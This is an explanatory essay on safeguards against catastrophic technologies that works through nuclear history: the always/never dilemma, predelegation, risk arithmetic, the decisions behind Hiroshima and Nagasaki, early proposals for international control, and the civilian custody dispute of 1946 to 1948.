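# Safeguards against catastrophic technologies that do not depend on leaders' good intentions

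## Why a leader's good intentions may not be enough

A few technologies can kill people on a vast scale. Nuclear weapons are the best documented, but certain pathogens and chemical agents can too, and many researchers would now add advanced artificial intelligence. For each technology, a small number of presidents, officers, scientists, company heads and others make decisions on which millions of lives may depend. Nearly all of them would rather not cause a catastrophe. Still, since 1945 governments have built locks, rules, agencies and treaties so that safety does not depend on that preference alone. Scholars still disagree about how many of these safeguards work.

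A safeguard is any arrangement that makes a catastrophe less likely, whatever the person in charge intends. The term "IAEA safeguards" is narrower and refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civilian nuclear plants.

### What a safeguard can limit

Safeguards may be institutional, technical or legal. An institutional safeguard is a rule or division of labour inside an organisation, such as the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to take part in any critical act. A legal safeguard is a statute or treaty, often with provision for verification, which means collecting evidence that a party is keeping the agreement.

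Technical safeguards are built into the machine itself. *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver's 2017 testimony to a US Senate committee, describes two of them. Sensors block a detonation unless the warhead has gone through the spin and changes of altitude of a real attack, so dropping it does not set it off. The permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock, prevents anyone from arming the weapon without a code held elsewhere. An institution must still decide who holds the codes.

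A safeguard can limit who possesses a weapon, who may order its use, or who is physically able to use it. Physical and legal possession is called custody. The recognised right to order a nuclear attack is called use authority. In the United States, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains, only the president has this authority. It is called sole authority because the order needs nobody else's consent. The physical ability to use a weapon, however, can lie with people far from the president.

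On 27 October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, an American U-2 spy plane lost its way over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American F-102s took off from Alaska to bring it home. Martin Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, a submission to a study of nuclear risk ordered by Congress, points out that the F-102s were carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the crisis. Each F-102 had a single seat, so whatever the rules on authority were, the only remaining control was the pilot's discipline. The Soviet fighters never reached the U-2, and the F-102s never met them.

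### The always/never dilemma

Taking the nuclear missiles off those fighters would have removed the danger but left the planes less ready for a Soviet attack. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, because an enemy who thinks a surprise attack could disable them has a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority, and measures that help meet one of these requirements tend to make the other harder to meet.

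Robert Sprague, an industrialist who helped lead a review of American defences in 1957, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he had warned President Eisenhower, in front of the service chiefs, that American bombers could not retaliate if their only warning was the detection of an attack already under way. By his account, a third of the bomber force was in the air around the clock within a week, and after nine months more than 168 planes could take off in the warning time available. This made retaliation more reliable, but keeping bombers on constant alert also creates more chances for them to crash with weapons aboard and for crews to make mistakes.

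Predelegation raises the same difficulty. It means giving subordinates permission in advance to use weapons in stated circumstances, for instance if an attack has killed the president. An enemy then gains little by striking the capital, but more people can start a nuclear war, some of them frightened and badly informed. Giles David Arceneaux argues that states which pass the ability to use weapons down to lower commanders early in a crisis make escalation more likely. Feaver thinks there is no single right balance and that leaders need to adjust it as technology and rivals change. Even a leader with the best motives may misjudge it.

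### How harm gets past a well-meaning leader

Setting that balance badly is one source of trouble. A catastrophe can happen in at least six ways even if the leader does not want one.

- The leader does not know what others are doing in his name. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues, in a 2025 book that AIP (the American Institute of Physics) summarises, that President Truman understood Hiroshima to be a city only after its bombing.
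- A subordinate acts alone. In October 1962 a Soviet submarine captain, believing that war might have begun, ordered his crew to arm a nuclear torpedo before a fellow officer talked him down; the story rests on one crew member's account, which came out forty years later.
- Something goes wrong by accident, as with the lost U-2, or when a bomber crashes with its bombs aboard.
- A rival does not reciprocate. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, on its own terms, and the Soviet Union went on building a bomb.
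- The leader misjudges under pressure. President Kennedy and almost all his advisers at first favoured air strikes on Cuba followed by an invasion, and none of them knew that Soviet forces there had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel one.
- A successor wants something else. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987; its collapse in 2019 is the event from which *Framing the Bomb* dates a new and less restrained nuclear age.

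No single safeguard covers every case on the list. A coded lock may stop the submarine captain, but it won't stop a leader's successor, who inherits the codes.

### Small yearly risks over long periods

Any one of these failures may be unlikely in a given year. The trouble is that the years add up. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year is then 0.99, and the chance of getting through fifty in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times, which is about 0.605. That leaves a 39.5% chance of at least one disaster. For a yearly chance *p* over *n* years the rule is

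P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Safeguards that cut the yearly risk tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would reduce the fifty-year risk from about 40% to about 4.9%. That is a great improvement, but most people would still not accept a risk that high from a power station. Adding up the yearly chances works only when the total is small. A risk of 1% a year comes to about 63% over a century, not 100%, as Hellman (2012) calculates in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*.

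The calculation assumes that the yearly chance is constant and that the years are independent, so what happens in one does not alter the odds in the next. Neither is true of nuclear war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman judges that the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably held more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years from 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. He still uses a constant rate for future risk because nobody knows when the next such month will come. Concentrating the risk in a few years does not lower the total. Forty-nine years at zero and one year at 50% also average 1% a year, but they give a 50% chance of disaster, compared with 39.5% for 50 years at a constant 1%. Dependence between years can push the total up or down. A near miss may frighten governments into precautions, while soured relations may keep the danger high for a decade.

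Nobody knows the real yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war. Hellman estimates it at about 1%, give or take a factor of three, by ruling out higher and lower figures. He has a solid argument that 10% is almost surely too high, since the world would then have had less than one chance in 500 of surviving sixty years of mutual deterrence. His case against 0.1% is an intuition. At that rate, current policies could run for something like a thousand years before a war, which he and most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled find too good to be true.

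In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) instead asked 110 specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction, to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median was 5% and the superforecasters' 1%, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Spread evenly over two decades, these estimates come to about 0.25% and 0.05% a year, well under Hellman's figure. At 0.25% a year, the fifty-year risk is still about 12%.

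The long peace since 1945 is weaker evidence that the yearly risk of disaster is low than one might hope. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely, and then saw fifty years pass without a disaster, should still think there is a 39% chance that the risk is 1%.

### The case for relying on people anyway

Even safeguards that take decisions out of human hands depend on people to write the rules, maintain them and notice when they have stopped working, and those people have intentions too. Feaver divides nuclear command into hardware (the locks), software (the procedures, such as who may release the codes) and "wetware" (the people), and he told the senators that the people matter most. Past reviews of the American system found faulty procedures and human problems more often than faulty equipment. Tight control can also lead subordinates to work around restrictions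 that get in the way of the job, and headquarters may never hear of it.

Engineers could have removed people from the launch sequence decades ago. Feaver reports that every generation of strategic leaders has thought the idea foolhardy, since a person in the chain can also stop a disaster. In 1999, at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general refused an order from an American superior because he feared it would bring NATO troops into combat with Russians. But Hellman estimates very roughly a one-half chance that another general in the same post would have agreed with the American, so this kind of safeguard is unreliable.

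A safeguard binds wise leaders as well as rash ones. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that American aircraft would attack any Soviet missile site that shot down a U-2 over Cuba. Four days later a missile shot one down and killed the pilot, but Kennedy held back, which infuriated his military. An automatic response would have taken that choice from him. This is a good argument against rules that prescribe action, but a weaker one against letting a second person veto a nuclear attack, since a veto would not have stopped Kennedy from holding back. A veto's drawback is on the "always" side: it could hinder a president who has minutes to answer an incoming strike. It is also not obvious that vetoes would provide most of the safety. Respondents in the forecasting study thought a multilateral channel for crisis communication was the most promising measure, and rated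 ending the American president's sole authority as relatively less important.

Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the character of leaders hardly matters. A government that starts a conventional war can hope to win and expects limited suffering even if it loses, but one that attacks a nuclear state may lose its cities. Rulers can see this without fine calculation, because a few surviving warheads are enough to destroy them, and they need not be wise or kind to be deterred, because they want a country left to rule. Waltz considered two hard cases, Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, and noted that both became cautious once their hold on power was at risk. He was not much worried about coups, because the plotters would have no obvious target for a nuclear weapon, or about weak civilian control, because generals dislike uncertainty and may be more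 careful than politicians. Three decades later, in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he wrote that having nuclear weapons "overwhelms the character of the states that possess them".

This argument has considerable merit. The major powers have not fought a general war since 1945, even though some have had very unpromising governments. But the later essay overstates the record by claiming that nuclear states have never fought one another and using India and Pakistan as the key example. The two countries fought in 1999, the year after both tested nuclear weapons. That war stayed small, which is consistent with the more careful 1981 version of the argument, that nuclear states may still fight but not for large gains.

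The weakness of Waltz's theory is that it covers only the decision to attack, and several of the routes to catastrophe involve no such decision. He cites Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 as examples of nuclear caution, which is fair to the two leaders but leaves out the submarine captain. Waltz does list protection against accidental and unauthorised use among the requirements of a deterrent force, but he assumes that states will provide it because they have every incentive to. His argument therefore depends on such safeguards being in place.

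Scott Sagan disputes that assumption in his joint book with Waltz, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He says leaders may intend to act rationally, but large organisations shape what they know and how their orders are carried out. These organisations run on routines, look for information where they have looked before, and contain units with their own interests. Sagan treats the United States as the hard test for his view because its military is professional and under firm civilian control. He reasons that problems found there will probably be worse elsewhere. Outside the nuclear field, fear of retaliation also does nothing to stop a pathogen from leaking from a laboratory.

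### Why dangerous technologies are hard to give up

If the risk mounts every year, the simplest remedy would be to get rid of the weapons. States keep them partly because they believe in deterrence. The political scientist Matthew Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people today enjoy whatever peace it brings, while much of the expected harm falls on people in the distant future. Each government can reasonably hope that the disaster will not come during its own term.

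His later article, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), adds a problem of timing known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, a society could still turn it down, but people do not yet agree that it is dangerous. By the time they agree, too much depends on it to give it up easily. In the 1940s leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time the danger was common knowledge, alliances, careers and war plans had come to depend on the bomb, which is an example of technological lock-in. Mian and Pelopidas (2022) similarly describe a weapons system as resting on a social system that researches, produces, justifies and maintains it.

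Nuclear weapons would be hard to abolish even if a generation wanted to give them up. Waltz points out that warheads are small enough to move in a van, so every state would suspect the others of hiding a few and would have a strong reason to hide some of its own.

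## How Hiroshima and Nagasaki changed thinking about control

If a technology is easiest to restrain while it is new, the best time to restrain nuclear weapons was during the Second World War, before any government relied on them. The United States built the first ones in secret, with British help, in the Manhattan Project. It dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. By 1944, several people inside the project had already concluded that the world needed controls on these weapons, and some of them had told Churchill and Roosevelt so, although many people suppose that the idea came from the horror of the attacks.

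### The British veto

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) set the first legal safeguard on the use of nuclear weapons, before any had been built. In it, Roosevelt and Churchill promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent", so on paper no American president could order an atomic attack alone.

Both governments kept the promise. On 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told a joint committee at the Pentagon that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records this in a few lines. The consent covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

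Historians disagree about why Britain agreed so easily to the use of the bomb. Britain's official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, thought the British knew they were too weak to do anything else. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein thought Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and so had his own reasons to favour its use. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, objects that both accounts treat Britain as if it had a single mind. The three men closest to Churchill on atomic matters all had misgivings about using the bomb without diplomatic preparation: Sir John Anderson, who ran the British project; Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser; and Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington. Halifax went to the American secretary of war, Henry Stimson, on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning.

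Churchill avoided the argument by keeping the weapon secret from almost everyone. When Anderson asked him to brief the cabinet and the chiefs of staff, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister days before Hiroshima, knew "absolutely nothing" about the weapon. Nobody can say whether a British refusal would have stopped the Americans. But requiring a second party's consent is a weak safeguard when the only person able to refuse is enthusiastic about the weapon and has kept the facts from everyone who might disagree.

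### Bohr's argument for an early approach

Anderson had raised the larger question a year earlier, in March 1944, when he told Churchill that the world would have either international control of atomic energy or an arms race with the Soviet Union. Churchill turned him down twice, the second time in April. Anderson and his colleagues then sent someone more famous, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark the previous autumn. Hymans found in the British archives that officials coached Bohr at every step, though the usual story is that he campaigned almost alone.

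In a July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, Bohr argued that other industrial countries would be able to copy the bomb project, because it had turned out smaller than anyone expected and its methods would become simpler. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his warning that any lead "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He thought that preventing a secret arms race would take far more openness about factories and military preparations than states had ever allowed, and that they would accept it only in return for a guarantee of common security. He wanted this proposed while the Allies were still fighting on the same side and the bomb was unfinished. In March 1945, he warned that a later offer might look like an attempt at coercion.

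Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 lasted half an hour and went badly. Churchill talked to Cherwell about other things, and when Bohr asked whether he might write to him, Churchill said he would be honoured to get a letter, "but not about politics". Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August. But three weeks later he and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park and initialled a secret note, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), in which they rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb to seek an agreement on its "control and use". They also ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr was leaking nothing to the Russians.

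Bohr's message had barely reached the people who might have supported it. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, believed that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and then have Britain and America use it to keep the peace. Bohr had proposed nearly the opposite in his memorandum. Yet Bush and his colleague James Conant had independently reached much the same view as Bohr. They expected a Soviet bomb in three or four years and wanted free exchange of science under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, also recorded his dismay that the president was settling post-war atomic policy with Churchill before consulting his own advisers.

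Roosevelt showed none of them the Hyde Park note, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, and Bush and Conant's proposal never reached him. When he died in April 1945, his successor, Harry Truman, did not know the note existed. American officials had no authenticated copy, so Stimson had to ask the British for one. It arrived with a covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

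### What the Chicago scientists predicted

Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed many scientists' reason for joining the Manhattan Project. In June, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, wrote to the government about what would follow the first use of the bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and that an arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years, but it tested a bomb after four, in August 1949.

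The Franck Report's case against a surprise atomic attack on Japan was meant to persuade both those who thought an international ban on the bomb was possible and those who didn't. If a ban was possible, a surprise attack would ruin the chance of one, because few would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and dropped it without warning. It would be better to explode a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the Allied nations. If a ban was impossible, any explosion, even a demonstration, would start an arms race, so the United States should delay it and use the time to extend its lead.

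The argument for delay depends on other countries knowing little until they see an explosion, but Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project. The scientists knew that leaks could spoil the plan but did not realize that they already had. They also doubted that the first bombs would be enough to make Japan surrender. By contrast, Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that a scientific panel advising the government concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender.

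Franck and his colleagues described two ways to control nuclear weapons. Inspectors living at the mines could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough to produce bomb material on a large scale. If governments trusted each other more, they could allow unlimited production but account for every pound of uranium. Franck and his colleagues thought any treaty would need working inspection, because no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. If international control failed, the only protection they could think of was to scatter America's cities and industries until no 500 square miles were worth attacking.

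The physicist Leo Szilard, who had also signed the Franck Report, drafted a petition to Truman in July that drew 68 signatures from the Chicago laboratory. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. He also warned that whichever nation set the precedent might bear responsibility for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". According to the Nuclear Museum, neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima.

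One recommendation that did reach Truman came from a committee Stimson had formed to consider atomic policy. It advised telling the Soviets about the bomb before using it, and perhaps proposing talks on how to make it "an aid to peace". At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman mentioned to Stalin a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not mention talks. Stalin, who knew Truman meant the atomic bomb, said he hoped it would be used well against Japan.

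These warnings failed for several reasons. Churchill and Roosevelt considered Bohr's proposal and rejected it, expert advisers disagreed with Franck, and Szilard's petition did not reach Truman. The scientists were also asking Truman to decide differently, when he may hardly have been deciding at all.

### How the bombings were decided

Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* is mostly about what Truman knew and when. In his view, the project Truman inherited "was essentially self-sustaining, did not seek nor require his input" (quoted in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*). Truman's first full briefing, on 25 April 1945, took no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page report and Stimson a three-page memorandum, and Groves later recalled the president complaining that he did not like to read papers. Groves described Truman's part in the affair as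 "one of noninterference".

The exception was Kyoto, the old imperial capital, which the planners had ranked as their best target. Stimson fought for weeks to remove it. He was already uneasy about the air war, because he had understood that American bombing of Japan would be precise and then read in the newspapers about the bombing of Tokyo. According to Stimson's diary, Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis" on 24 July that Kyoto should be spared. The reason Stimson gave was that destroying the city might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would turn to the Russians after the war.

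Truman seems to have understood the plan differently. In his journal the next day, he wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at military targets, meaning "soldiers and sailors" and "not women and children" (Truman, 1945). But Hiroshima was a large city with a military base in it, and fewer than 10% of the casualties were military. The planners chose this kind of target deliberately. In May they had agreed to aim at a small military target only if it lay inside a much larger area that the blast would also damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted.

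Wellerstein thinks the journal entry records a sincere mistake. In his view, Stimson had contrasted Kyoto with Hiroshima so strongly that Truman thought he was choosing between a city and a military base. The best support comes from five drafts of a radio speech that Wellerstein found in a speechwriter's papers (*A "purely military" target?*, 2018). From the second draft on, they describe Hiroshima as "purely a military base", wording much like the journal's. On the morning of 8 August, Stimson showed Truman an aerial photograph of the damage, and American newspapers began reporting enormous casualties. By the time Truman gave the speech on 9 August, "purely" had been removed, and a line about sparing women and children had become a wish to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible". Wellerstein says this evidence is not conclusive.

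Nagasaki was probably also a surprise to Truman. A telegram that Stimson showed him on 24 July gave dates for bombs "of tested type", the first about 6 August and the second about 24 August. It left out the untested uranium bomb, which was due at about the same time as the first of these. Anyone who overlooked the words "of tested type" would have expected one bomb and then a pause of more than two weeks. Instead, the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima, and a plutonium bomb of the tested type destroyed Nagasaki three days later.

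The army did not need to ask the president again before the second attack, because its order of 25 July authorised further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". This was predelegation with almost no conditions, and it may not have come from Truman. The historian Wellerstein says in an interview, Thomas's *Q&A* (2026), that he has seen no contemporary evidence that Truman even read the order. Stimson and General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, approved it. Marshall's approval is a problem for anyone who would rely on good intentions. He is the only senior American official with doubts on record from before Hiroshima about using the bomb on cities, according to the History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015).

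On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that another bomb would be ready to drop within about a week. Marshall wrote back on the memo, "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of killing another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like killing "all those kids". Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, takes the memo and the diary entry together as evidence that Truman was claiming personal control over any further use.

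After Truman's order of 10 August, the atomic bombing would stop unless he ordered more, whereas before it would have continued unless he stepped in. The order did not rule out further attacks. Unredacted's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017) describes a British embassy telegram, sent hours before news of the Japanese surrender reached Truman, that portrayed him as weighing a third atomic attack.

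### Rival readings of the same documents

Most historians have asked why Truman chose to use the bomb. The traditional answer, which Stimson gave in a 1947 article, is that it was militarily necessary to end the war and save lives. Truman supported this account in a speech he drafted in December 1945, which called the bombing "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said that he and Stimson had weighed it prayerfully. But both men were writing after the bombings, when they had critics to answer. *Meditations*, a Redactions post on Wellerstein's blog, sets out a middle position, which holds that no contemporary evidence shows advisers giving Truman one casualty figure for using the bomb and another for not using it. The United States was still planning to invade in November and expected to drop as many bombs as necessary.

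Gar Alperovitz argued in 1965 that the bombings were meant mainly to impress the Soviet Union. There is good evidence that officials had Moscow in mind. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, thought a monopoly on the bomb would make the Soviets easier to manage, and Churchill found Truman "a changed man" at Potsdam after Truman read the report of the first test. The evidence is weaker that they would have spared Japan if there had been no Soviet Union to impress. John Dower and Ronald Takaki stressed hatred of the Japanese, which also appears in Truman's journal. In the entry where he rules out bombing Kyoto, he calls the Japanese "savages, ruthless, merciless and fanatic".

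Other writers ask whether diplomacy could have ended the war. *Was There a Diplomatic Alternative?* describes how former president Herbert Hoover visited Truman on 28 May 1945 and urged him to change the surrender terms. Japan kept its emperor in the end, so an earlier settlement is conceivable, but this does not show that Japan's leaders would have accepted one in June.

Wellerstein accepts that all these motives may have played a part but, unlike most scholars, he takes "purely military" at face value. The obvious objection is that people write comforting things in journals that they half know to be untrue, and no document can rule this out. In its favour, his reading explains why the wording of the speech changed when it did. In his review *The Burden of the Bomb*, the former intelligence official Lauder compares Truman's conduct to a later nuclear decision that a political scientist described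 as "How to Decide without Actually Choosing".

Historians disagree about how much Truman understood, but that matters less for the design of safeguards than the procedure itself. It did not require anyone to make sure he knew what the target was, how many bombs would be dropped, or when he would have his last chance to object, so any understanding he had depended on luck.

### Four lessons from the same shock

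The bombings made the danger public, but people drew very different conclusions from it.

In July, Stimson had advised Truman to go slowly on sharing anything with Russia while it remained a police state, but by 11 September he had reversed his position. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) argued that the bomb could not be used to pressure the Soviet Union into reform, and that trying would only make the Soviets more suspicious. He thought it mattered much less whether they took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether they would be willing partners once they had it. He proposed that America, Britain and the Soviet Union stop making bombs, lock up the existing ones, and agree that none of them would use one unless all three governments consented, which would extend the Quebec Agreement's consent clause to the Soviet Union.

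"The only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him," Stimson wrote in his memorandum. It contains no plan for inspection, which the Chicago scientists had thought indispensable. Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith, but thought the alternative was riskier. Many atomic scientists also wanted international control. In *One World or None*, a popular collection of essays from 1946, Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer and others told the public that the secret of the bomb would not last and that there was no defence against it.

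Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale, accepted those two premises but concluded in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that if a country could be sure of retaliating after a surprise attack, nobody would gain by attacking it. He argued that the chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, must now be to prevent them. Franck and his colleagues had already considered and rejected this idea, because an enemy afraid of being outgunned might be tempted to strike first. Brodie answered that the number of bombs mattered less than whether enough of them would survive to hit back.

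William Borden, a former bomber pilot, doubted that threats would keep the peace forever. In *There Will Be No Time* (1946), he argued that without a world government another war was likely, and that it would be fought with nuclear-armed rockets and end before a country could mobilise. He thought each side would do best to attack the other's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The United States therefore needed forces ready in advance to fight and win such a war. A country that follows Borden needs weapons it can fire at very short notice, which means giving the "always" side of Feaver's dilemma far more weight than the "never" side.

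Groves and Byrnes wanted to keep the monopoly for as long as possible, and most of the public agreed. In polls in late September, around 70% of Americans and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets, according to the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control*.

### Did the shock produce control?

Most of the proposals for control that governments discussed in the autumn of 1945 had been around before August.

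| Proposal | Before Hiroshima | After Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|
| Use only with another state's consent | *Quebec Agreement*, 1943 | Stimson's three-power version, September 1945 |
| Open exchange of atomic science | Bohr, and Bush and Conant, 1944 | First stage of Bush's plan, November 1945 |
| International inspection | Bush and Conant, 1944; Franck and colleagues, 1945 | Second stage of Bush's plan |
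| No further bomb without the president's express order | No such rule in the strike order | Truman's order, 10 August 1945 |

The bombings brought the question of how to control atomic weapons to a wider audience. Before August 1945, secrecy had kept it from nearly everyone, including most of the British cabinet. Afterwards no government could ignore it. But the wider audience was also harder to persuade, and the chance of agreeing on controls shrank within weeks.

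Truman told Stimson that he agreed about taking Russia into America's confidence. But when Stimson put his plan to the cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office, the discussion turned to whether to give away the secret of the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, called the bomb "the property of the American people". Byrnes had gone to a conference of foreign ministers in London hoping that the monopoly would make the Soviets more agreeable. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and made no concessions. Byrnes came home with little faith in the bomb as a bargaining tool and little interest in negotiating about it. On 10 October he told colleagues that he would urge Truman to procrastinate.

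Work on policy resumed only because the British and Canadian prime ministers were coming to Washington. A week before the visit, Byrnes asked Bush for a plan. Bush proposed opening laboratories to foreign scientists, then exchanging practical information under inspection, and finally limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. Byrnes asked what America would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves suggested that, once talks had got far enough, the president could announce an end to bomb production and have the material stored in bars for use in power stations. They wrote that America would lose little by this, except that the material would be unavailable for bombs "without a period of preparation".

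Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King of Canada adopted the substance of Bush's plan in a declaration on 15 November, 98 days after Nagasaki, and called for a United Nations commission to work out the details. Byrnes liked the United Nations route partly because it postponed direct, substantive talks with the Soviets. Stimson had warned against it because he expected Moscow to give little weight to a debate among many nations. The American proposals of 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal report and the Baruch plan, came out of this process but did not lead to an agreement.

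There may never have been much chance of an agreement on control. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any terms. But Washington never made him the direct offer that Stimson wanted, so the failure to reach an agreement in 1945 is not good evidence that he would have refused. Nor can anyone compare what happened with a world in which the bomb was first revealed by a demonstration on an island. The claim that only a catastrophe could have put control on the agenda is therefore hard to test, and the record of 1944 counts against it.

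Truman's order of 10 August took effect at once because it needed no agreement from Moscow, Congress or the cabinet. It stopped the army from dropping more atomic bombs without his approval, but it did not restrain a president who wanted to use them.

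## Who keeps the weapons: civilian custody and its erosion

Truman's order of August 1945 worked because the army obeyed it. Civilian custody can be a firmer safeguard, because an armed service that has no bombs cannot drop one on its own, even if its commanders disagree with their orders. Partly for this reason, the United States gave its atomic bombs to a civilian agency at the end of 1946. By 1961 the armed forces held about nine-tenths of a far larger stockpile, although no president had announced a change of principle.

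### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In the autumn of 1945 Congress considered a bill that would have let serving officers sit on the board governing atomic energy and manage its daily work. Opponents feared that military control would bring an unthinking arms race and drive scientists away. Many also thought that a force this destructive belonged with civilians who answered directly to the president. Congress instead passed a bill sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon. The resulting *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five full-time civilians, and made it responsible for developing, manufacturing and keeping atomic weapons. A liaison committee still represented the services, and the act required a member of the armed forces to head the commission's Division of Military Application.

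The Act also let the president bypass civilian custody by directing the AEC to hand bombs over to the services whenever he judged that national defence required it. He did not need the agreement of Congress or the commission, and the Act set no limit on the number of bombs. It left open who could order their use. President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out that the Act contains nothing about using the weapons, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the president's power to order a nuclear attack.

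The United States had few atomic bombs at first. In April 1947 Truman was shocked to learn that the country had about 13, none of them assembled. In *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, Wellerstein (2012) estimates that an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would have taken at least weeks to launch. Officers could not look at an empty bomb casing without a full FBI investigation.

The armed services wanted the bombs anyway, and were pressing hard for them by the spring of 1948, after a Soviet-backed coup in Czechoslovakia. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to maintain. General Kenneth Nichols replied that crews could rely on a weapon only if they had handled, assembled and repaired it themselves. He also wanted a single chain of command from the president to the fighting units, because confusion under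 divided control might keep someone from acting. On 24 June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

### The meeting of 21 July 1948

The two sides met with Truman four weeks into the blockade. Wellerstein (2025) recounts the meeting mainly from the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, who was not a neutral witness. James Forrestal, by then secretary of defense, also described it in his diary, but Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, considers Lilienthal's account fuller.

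Forrestal brought the secretaries of the army and the air force and several other military representatives, and Lilienthal brought his fellow commissioners. Forrestal wanted Lilienthal to speak first, but Lilienthal refused because the military was the side that wanted a change. So Forrestal's deputy began reading a dense letter aloud. Truman snapped, "I can read," when the deputy proposed to read the supporting papers as well.

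Forrestal gave four reasons for requesting the whole stockpile. He argued that splitting control between two organisations would slow the response to a surprise attack and create an unreasonable risk of mistakes and confusion. The people who would use the bomb in combat had to know it well, he said, which took constant inspection and handling. The military could also spread the bombs among different bases, ready for prompt delivery if the president approved their use, and its experience with the weapons would help scientists design better ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, and all three service secretaries supported him.

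Lilienthal told Truman that only the AEC had the expertise to look after the bombs safely. He put more weight on the principle of civilian control, but said that was for the president to decide and that telling Truman about atomic policy would be "like trying to teach grandmother how to spin".

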